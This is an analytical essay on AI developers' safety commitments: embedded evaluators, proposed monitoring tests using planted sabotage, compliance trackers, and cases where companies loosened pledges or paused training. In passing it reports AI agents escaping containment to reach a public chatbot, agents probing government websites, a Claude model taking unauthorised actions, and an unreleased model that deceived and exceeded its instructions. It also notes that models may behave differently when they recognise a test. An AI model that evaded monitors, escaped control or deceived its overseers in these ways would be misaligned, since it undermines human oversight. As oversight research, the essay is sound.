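| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, best released model | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The September model already scored higher than Fable 5.2, which was still Anthropic's best released model in early December. The November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, more than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. An outsider who judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated its capabilities throughout the autumn. They would have learned this only because Kaplan chose to publish the figures, which a company hiding a breach would not have done.

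The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed closing the gap between internal and public models by requiring companies to release a model publicly before using it for AI research. Mowshowitz understands the motive but fears this would give a company a reason to release a dangerous model if it was very useful for research. Giving a few trusted outsiders access to unreleased models avoids that incentive, and it is the main purpose of embedded evaluators.

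### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September Amodei promised embedded evaluators, which he called the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. They are to check Anthropic's training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations.

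The six people on METR's team have company computers and desks in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to remove sensitive findings.

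That exception mattered a great deal in the first results. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason and, for a company that wants to slow the race, also a safety reason. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

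Readers learn what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, and have to trust METR for the rest. This is much better than having to trust Anthropic, but it doesn't let another expert check METR's reasoning. That matters because METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's August risk report covered models it had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR had looked at much the same data and could still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. The disagreement had little practical effect in this case. If the threshold had been a limit on superintelligence, Anthropic's reading would have prevailed,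 because the evaluators' job, as Amodei describes it, is to verify, report and assess, and doesn't include the power to halt a training run.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and the two organisations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors are backed by a government.

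He wrote this in September, before the evaluators had started. METR's public disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that it can contradict its host, but the disagreement was mild and concerned a past model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the next one were at stake. His point about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that Anthropic can dismiss is most useful while Anthropic wants to keep its promise. A dismissal would at least be visible, though, so even a revocable arrangement makes rivals, staff and lawmakers more likely to notice trouble.

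Other developers have done only part of this. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and METR says they found several new weaknesses. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let METR test internal models for a joint risk report, though each company approved what non-public evidence could appear in it. These visits were temporary, but an outsider checking a standing promise needs to be there on an ordinary day, when nobody has prepared for an inspection. The auditors that the White House Accord calls for may provide this, depending on what the companies let them see.

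### A pass mark for monitoring

The other half of Pachocki's proposal is that people must be able to understand and monitor their models before going past a limit. Better measurements of capability would not settle whether they can. A limit binds only if somebody can say that a developer has failed this condition.

Part of this question can be tested. Evaluators could instruct a model to attempt sabotage in ways they have planned, mix these attempts with normal work, and count how many the monitors catch. If the pass mark is missing fewer than one attempt in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that the monitors meet it. That is expensive but feasible. Evaluators would also have to cap false alarms, because a monitor could otherwise pass by flagging everything.

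Such a test would leave out any attempts the evaluators hadn't thought of, and the weaknesses found at OpenAI in three weeks suggest that evaluators usually miss some. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, and the models that most need monitoring are likely to be the best at recognising one. Evaluators also need to know whether people could monitor a model beyond the limit, but under the promise no such model exists yet, so they have to test weaker models and extrapolate.

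For these reasons, outsiders would learn much more from a failure than from a pass. If monitors miss planted sabotage in today's models, the developer should not train a stronger one, and the result is clear enough that outsiders could hold it to that. If the monitors catch everything, the developer has met a minimum requirement, but the real question is still a matter of judgement. That judgement would be easier if developers moved in small steps. They could agree that each pass permits a fall in loss of, say, 0.02 before the next test, so that evaluators never have to extrapolate far. At the rate OpenAI's loss has been falling since February, that would mean a test about every seven weeks.

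Evaluators would also have to decide what "people" means here. No human team can read everything that large numbers of AI agents write, so companies already use AI to do most of the monitoring. If the monitor is a frontier model, passing the evaluation shows that one AI can catch another, and people remain in control only to the extent that they have good reason to trust the monitor.

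## Have developers done what they said they would?

AI developers have been making smaller safety promises for several years, so there is a record to check. In the latest broad assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), none of the nine companies earned better than a C+. Such grades conflate three questions: whether a company published the document it promised, whether it followed that document, and whether it would have acted differently without the promise. A company could publish a testing policy on time, ignore it, and still satisfy anyone who checked only its website. Another could follow its policy fully, but run the same tests without one because its customers require them. Only the third question is about whether promises change what companies do, and researchers have the least evidence on it.

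### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of promises with conduct. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. It scores all 16 signatories: the original seven, eight more that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company got a point only if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

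The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government.

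A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. Silence can be sensible, since a detailed account of security also helps thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop models and so had few weights to protect. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three security indicators from public documents, so companies can disclose something about their security without helping thieves much.

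Other scores are too generous. The average for watermarking and labelling AI-made content was 92%, but half of the companies didn't generate audio or images and automatically got full marks. The average among the eight that did was 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when their other actions undercut those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

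All 16 companies kept their promise to report what their models can do, but they would presumably have done so anyway, because customers want to know. Their perfect score on that indicator is therefore almost no evidence that the promise had an effect, and the same may be true of other points they earned.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check because they had a deadline. Signatories were to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of 10 February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows that about a month after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's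 framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Sources differ on whether those two met the commitment, so some list six companies that missed it and others, such as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), list eight.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies just after the deadline. Ten had not fully met the commitment, and six of those got an F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, summarises the same tracker, listing six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short. Even the highest grade, Anthropic's, was only a B-. A company could keep every promise it made in Seoul and still get a mediocre grade, because the commitment let each company decide how strict its thresholds would be, and The Midas Project found the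 thresholds vague.

The six companies that missed the deadline still had no framework when SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, reviewed the field at the end of 2025. In July 2026, more than two years after the promise, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish full frameworks.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI review, scored the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A commitment that the company "will" do something earned more credit than a statement that it "may consider" it. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A framework combining the best provision on each criterion from all twelve would have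 scored 54%.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, borrowed from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A low score usually means that a company promised little, or promised it too loosely for anyone to check, rather than that it broke a promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and several used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often could not "determine whether commitments have been kept".

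The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. It also notes that rankings depend on what the assessor counts. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this assessment, but AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and published test results, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A company can also rewrite a framework after someone has graded it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI had scored. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that 75% of the changes traced between successive versions of developers' frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. If a company loosens a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient, an auditor who checks only the current text will find nothing wrong.

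### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Besides documents, they looked at test results, lawsuits, lobbying and answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The table shows the results alongside those of the two earlier studies.

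| Developer | White House commitments with public evidence, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
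| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

The companies rank in a similar order in all three columns, so the assessors are probably picking up a real difference between them, even if it is partly a difference in how much they publish. The scores themselves are much less informative because they depend on what was assessed. OpenAI scores 83% from Wang and colleagues, who asked whether it had taken certain steps at all, but 33% from Stelling and colleagues, who compared its policy with the standards of high-risk industries. A company and its critics could therefore accurately quote very different scores.

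The index is also a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises, because the experts graded against their own view of good practice. DeepSeek got an F, but it had fewer promises to keep because it never signed the Seoul commitments. The Institute says it can't verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are true. It is a campaign group, and its panel includes the president of another. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much one harsh grader affected an average.

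Where the reviewers compared words with conduct, they found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from how those companies behaved commercially and what they wanted from lawmakers. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), described a "persistent gap" between published frameworks and safety practices. These are informed judgements, but nobody has yet turned them into a count of promises kept and broken.

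### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received that computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). According to Quartz's summary of the reports, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its allocation never came close to 20%. Tech Brew says a later New Yorker investigation put the figure at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

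The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

The percentages are hard to interpret because the pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and its total has grown enormously since. If the total grew tenfold, that fifth would be only 2% of the new total, so a team getting 2% might be getting everything it was promised. The refused requests are stronger evidence of a breach, though the accounts of them come from unnamed people on one side of a bitter dispute. OpenAI could also argue that safety work elsewhere in the company counts and that the four years don't end until July 2027. Only OpenAI's internal usage records could settle the question.

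The episode is discouraging even on the reading most favorable to OpenAI. The company's pledge was specifically about superintelligence and included a number, yet outsiders learned that something had gone wrong only when the people it was meant to benefit quit and talked to reporters.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in late March 2025. About three weeks later, it published a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

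The dispute is about what counts as a release. Google can reasonably say that a model changes during a trial period and that a report written too early would soon be out of date. But if anyone can use an experimental model, its users face the same risks as they would from a finished one. Because developers decide how long a trial lasts, one that wanted to avoid a promise tied to "release" could keep its models experimental indefinitely.

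A similar problem came up later with Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for hard reasoning problems. When Google updated it without new safety documents, the company said that the earlier model's evaluations still applied. When pressed, it added that further tests had shown the update to be safe for release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with a model card. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* infers from this that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model, which people had used for that week while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Google may well have done the tests in both cases, but it was late to publish the evidence others needed to check them.

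### xAI's missed deadline

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders, and set itself a new date of 10 May 2025 for the final version. It missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, citing The Midas Project. xAI (2025) dates its finished Risk Management Framework 20 August, 102 days late by its own timetable and more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

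In the meantime, xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July 2025 without publishing an account of its safety testing (Nolan, 2025). Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They add that the draft framework set specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and that the final version no longer included the thresholds.

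The finished document also committed xAI to little. It sets out thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". Its main test for misalignment is that a model should lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and says xAI had not replied to the criticism. By December xAI had written a new framework, which it says complies with California's law on frontier AI.

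Outsiders could easily see that xAI had missed its deadline. Google's critics had to argue about the meaning of a word, and nobody outside OpenAI could measure how many chips one of its teams was using. The more a promise concerns what happens inside a company, the longer a breach is likely to stay hidden. This would apply strongly to a limit on an unreleased model.

### Did the promises change anything?

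Most researchers have access only to published documents, so they can check whether a company published something but not whether it follows its policy. For that, they would need test logs, budgets and the minutes of release meetings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a qualitative review of AI governance, notes that developers have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions. Evaluators embedded in the company could start to fill this gap, but even they can't observe what the company would have done without the promise.

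Researchers can estimate the effect of a public promise only by making comparisons. The simplest is between what companies had done before a deadline and after it. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, counted four companies with frameworks in September 2024. About six months later, just after the Seoul deadline, there were twelve. Several of the new frameworks appeared within days of the deadline, which very likely contributed to the increase. This is the best evidence so far that a public promise can make AI companies act, though the action in this case was publishing a document.

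A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a promise from the effects of other changes in the same period, such as new laws or more alarming models. A better design also tracks companies that made no promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signatories published a safety report on launch day for 40% of their models before signing and 70% afterwards, while non-signatories went from 20% to 45% over the same period. The signatories improved by 30 percentage points, but the others improved by 25 without promising anything, so about five points can be attributed to the promise.

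Signing the Seoul commitments seems to have made no visible difference among five Chinese developers. None of the three signatories (Minimax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI) had published a framework by late 2025, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which never signed. In the Future of Life Institute's latest index, Zhipu, graded as Z.ai, scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, even though the Institute counts the Seoul commitments among its indicators. Five companies are too few to prove much, and Chinese regulation shapes all of them. The same comparison isn't possible in the United States, because nearly every frontier developer there signed.

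Companies also choose whether to sign, and the careful ones may sign first. The seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 later scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They suspect the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, the scores mostly reflect what kind of company signed early.

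A comparison within each company would avoid some of this. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than anything then released. Researchers could check whether companies tested models just above that threshold more thoroughly than models just below it. If the testing was much the same, the companies were probably following their ordinary practice. Stronger models need more testing anyway, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would give a better estimate of the promise's effect than another scorecard.

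### The case for the developers

Developers can fairly say that their record looks better when compared with where it began. Before September 2023, no AI company had published a framework for catastrophic risk. By the end of 2025, twelve had, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Although the Midas Project gave low grades, it found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had addressed the serious risks that experts worry about, including biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. Legislators in California and the European Union have since built on these documents.

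Testing before release, which costs companies money, has also become more common among the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US government's AI safety institute test their models directly, and both had people attack their models in every risk area that the White House text names. In the July 2026 index, OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers. Anthropic earned praise for evaluating whether its models scheme against their users.

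It is unclear how much of this testing results from developers' promises. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners so that others could assess its capabilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government requested this limited release. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models. A company that wants to keep selling its models has good reason to agree to such a request, whatever it promised in 2023.

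Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, says that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement. Companies may be testing more than they did in 2023, even though it has become harder for outsiders to judge how good those tests are.

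### From publishing a policy to stopping

Very little of this evidence concerns a limit on how capable AI may become, and none of the 30 White House indicators does. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks let the company decide whether to pause. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on "existential safety", which covers their plans for AI at or beyond human level, and the companies score lowest in this category. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. But the reviewers were judging plans and research, because no company had reached a limit that it was supposed to respect.

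We can still learn something from the smaller promises, and we learn more when companies break them than when they keep them. In the condition for keeping a promise, q(L + F) ≥ g, the gain g from skipping a policy document is tiny, perhaps a few weeks of staff time. A company that publishes one on schedule has shown only that it values its reputation more than that, so we can't infer what it would do if g were a hundred times larger. When xAI missed its deadline, everyone could see the breach and no court could punish it, so q was close to 1 and F was zero. If xAI was weighing gains against losses at all, it valued the trust it stood to lose less than a few weeks' work. It may instead have been disorganised, but a company too disorganised to finish a document might also struggle to halt a training run.

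In Seoul, companies did promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky, but the trackers graded only whether they had written such a policy down. The trackers could not grade whether a company would follow its policy, because that becomes clear only when a model crosses a threshold, the safeguards fall short, and the company has to give something up to comply.

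## What did developers do when a stated limit became costly?

In 2025 and 2026, several developers faced decisions where keeping a stated limit would have meant giving something up, or soon might. No company has yet had to decide whether to stop short of superintelligence, so these smaller decisions are the closest available tests of a red line. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each loosened a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI also halted training or kept finished models off the market, in some cases even though nothing they had published required it.

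### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still contained a "public commitment" that the company would neither train nor deploy a model that could do catastrophic harm if it lacked measures to keep the risk acceptable.

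In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level of safeguards for the first time, although it could not tell whether its new model had crossed the threshold. These safeguards were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.2, which had taken effect eight days earlier, made the level a little easier to apply because its security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

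Anthropic replaced the promise on 24 February 2026. It has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July. The table compares the older texts with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

| Situation | Versions 1 and 2 (2023–2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more capable model | Pause training or withhold the model | Publish the risks and explain why the benefits justify them; "strongly consider" pausing |
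| Rivals carry on without safeguards | Keep the safeguards, except in an emergency or if a rival has already crossed the threshold | Treat the strictest safeguards as advice to the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Anthropic is well ahead | No special rule | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| Future safety work | Meet the standard for the next level before reaching it | Publish goals that are "not hard commitments" and grade progress towards them |

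Version 3 added some useful safeguards. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, must both approve the report. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures.

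The pause promise now applies only when Anthropic is ahead, and the company is unlikely ever to meet its conditions. Anthropic must first have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must also have "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Rivals are so close behind that this second condition would probably fail even if the first were met. The duty also lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so Anthropic could go ahead as soon as a rival caught up, when holding back would be hardest.

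Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished only after stronger models had appeared. Second, governments had done little, and the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited the think tank RAND, which describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

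Anthropic says it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, and that it chose not to, which is to its credit. But it also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. Anthropic expands on this in the policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen".

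That concession matters to anyone who wants to rely on a red line. Anthropic kept the promise while the burden was reasonable, then gave it up because it expected the burden to become unreasonable, although no rival had forced it to.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now decide case by case, based on arguments it finds reasonable. But he writes, "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." Some outsiders had understood the old policy as binding Anthropic in advance. For them, openness about dropping the commitments is a poor substitute for keeping them, though they at least know that they can no longer count on the pause.

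### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI wrote an exception for rivals into its policy ten months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ranks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement as "High" or "Critical". The framework requires safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

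In the same revision, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The change is somewhat smaller than that contrast implies, because under the 2023 framework OpenAI scored a model's risk after adding safeguards, so a very capable model could still count as medium. Under the new version, OpenAI grades the model's capability first and then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also stopped tracking political persuasion under the framework and left it to its terms of service.

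The argument for the clause is that a safeguard protects nobody if the same dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. If anyone can get hacking help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI mainly loses customers by refusing to offer it. OpenAI also attached conditions when it announced the revision. It would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

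These conditions are better than most, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, and its leaders can reject the advice of the internal safety group that oversees the framework. The last condition also sets a standard that drops when the least careful company's safeguards do. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI and one rival both have safeguards of strength 8, and a third company releases a similar model with safeguards of strength 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the third company. If the rival has the same clause, it can do the same, so a company that made no commitment could cause both to weaken their safeguards.

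OpenAI has not said that it ever used the clause. In May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on new legal requirements, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Three months later, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the reason was that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, which were mostly conceived in 2023. The new version might be stricter, since OpenAI said that it wanted to go beyond the current framework and had already tightened its practices. But companies learn the most about whether a threshold is badly set when they reach it, which is also when they have the most to gain from moving it.

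### Google's weapons pledge

Google's case is older and does not concern superintelligence, but its promise was much simpler. In 2018, thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms.

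Google deleted the whole list in February 2025 and promised instead appropriate human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In an accompanying blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Human Rights Watch replied that the deletion showed why voluntary principles were no substitute for binding law.

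Google's leaders had changed their minds about whether the company should do military work at all, which may be a defensible view. The usual defence of revising a limit, that early thresholds were guesses, does not apply here, because the old pledge was clear and Google did not claim that new science had made it outdated. A promise made under pressure from staff may last only while they keep their bargaining power. Google made this one when staff were in open revolt, and by 2025 employees had much less power over such decisions. In April 2024 the company had fired dozens of people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

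### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI learned of the incident involving Hugging Face on 20 July 2026. It stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems for any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

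A second development makes this case the closest example yet of a red line in operation. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that point, and that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its work over safety. Altman linked the pause to the commitment, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

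OpenAI did less than the wording of its promise suggests. The text requires a halt to "further development", but some training and testing of Astra continued under tighter security. OpenAI said the whole episode had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It could reply that in August it had found only that Astra *might* be at the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at that level and set out the safeguards for release. The halt applies only until OpenAI has "specified" such safeguards, so the duty had arguably ended by the time the company formally accepted that Astra was at the Critical level. GPT-6 Astra went on sale that month.

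OpenAI probably acted in earnest. It wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. Unlike a two-week pause, that monitoring is an ongoing expense. But OpenAI published no figure for lost sales or research time, so outsiders can't compare its losses with those a serious limit on capability would involve.

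OpenAI paused training a second time after an agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot on 20 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that OpenAI had announced improved controls a month earlier, which suggests that the controls were insufficient. OpenAI said that it would resume training once it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

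OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, after a pause of at most eleven days. It announced this three weeks later, on 23 October, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. OpenAI did change its practice. Its frontier models now train without internet access, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to search for ways out of that environment. But OpenAI itself set the condition for resuming and judged that it had met it. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

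The competitive disadvantage that OpenAI later cited was probably small. An eleven-day pause is short even in a close race, and the company had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before it announced the pause. The episode shows that OpenAI will stop briefly when its own containment has visibly failed, but a limit on superintelligence would require it to stop for much longer, possibly before anything had gone wrong.

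### Anthropic's quieter pause

Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. It disclosed the pause at the beginning of September (Nolan, 2026). By then it had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

In mid-August, Anthropic had said that the safeguards in its latest risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. That statement was about what its policy required, so it does not contradict a pause the company chose for other reasons, but it does mean that Anthropic held back more than its policy demanded. The company did not advertise the pause while it was happening, so it can't have been seeking publicity, at least at first. An undisclosed pause is better evidence of a company's motives than a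 public one, although it cannot reassure rivals until they hear about it.

### The shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

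OpenAI made a real but limited sacrifice when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up perhaps a month of a better product. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

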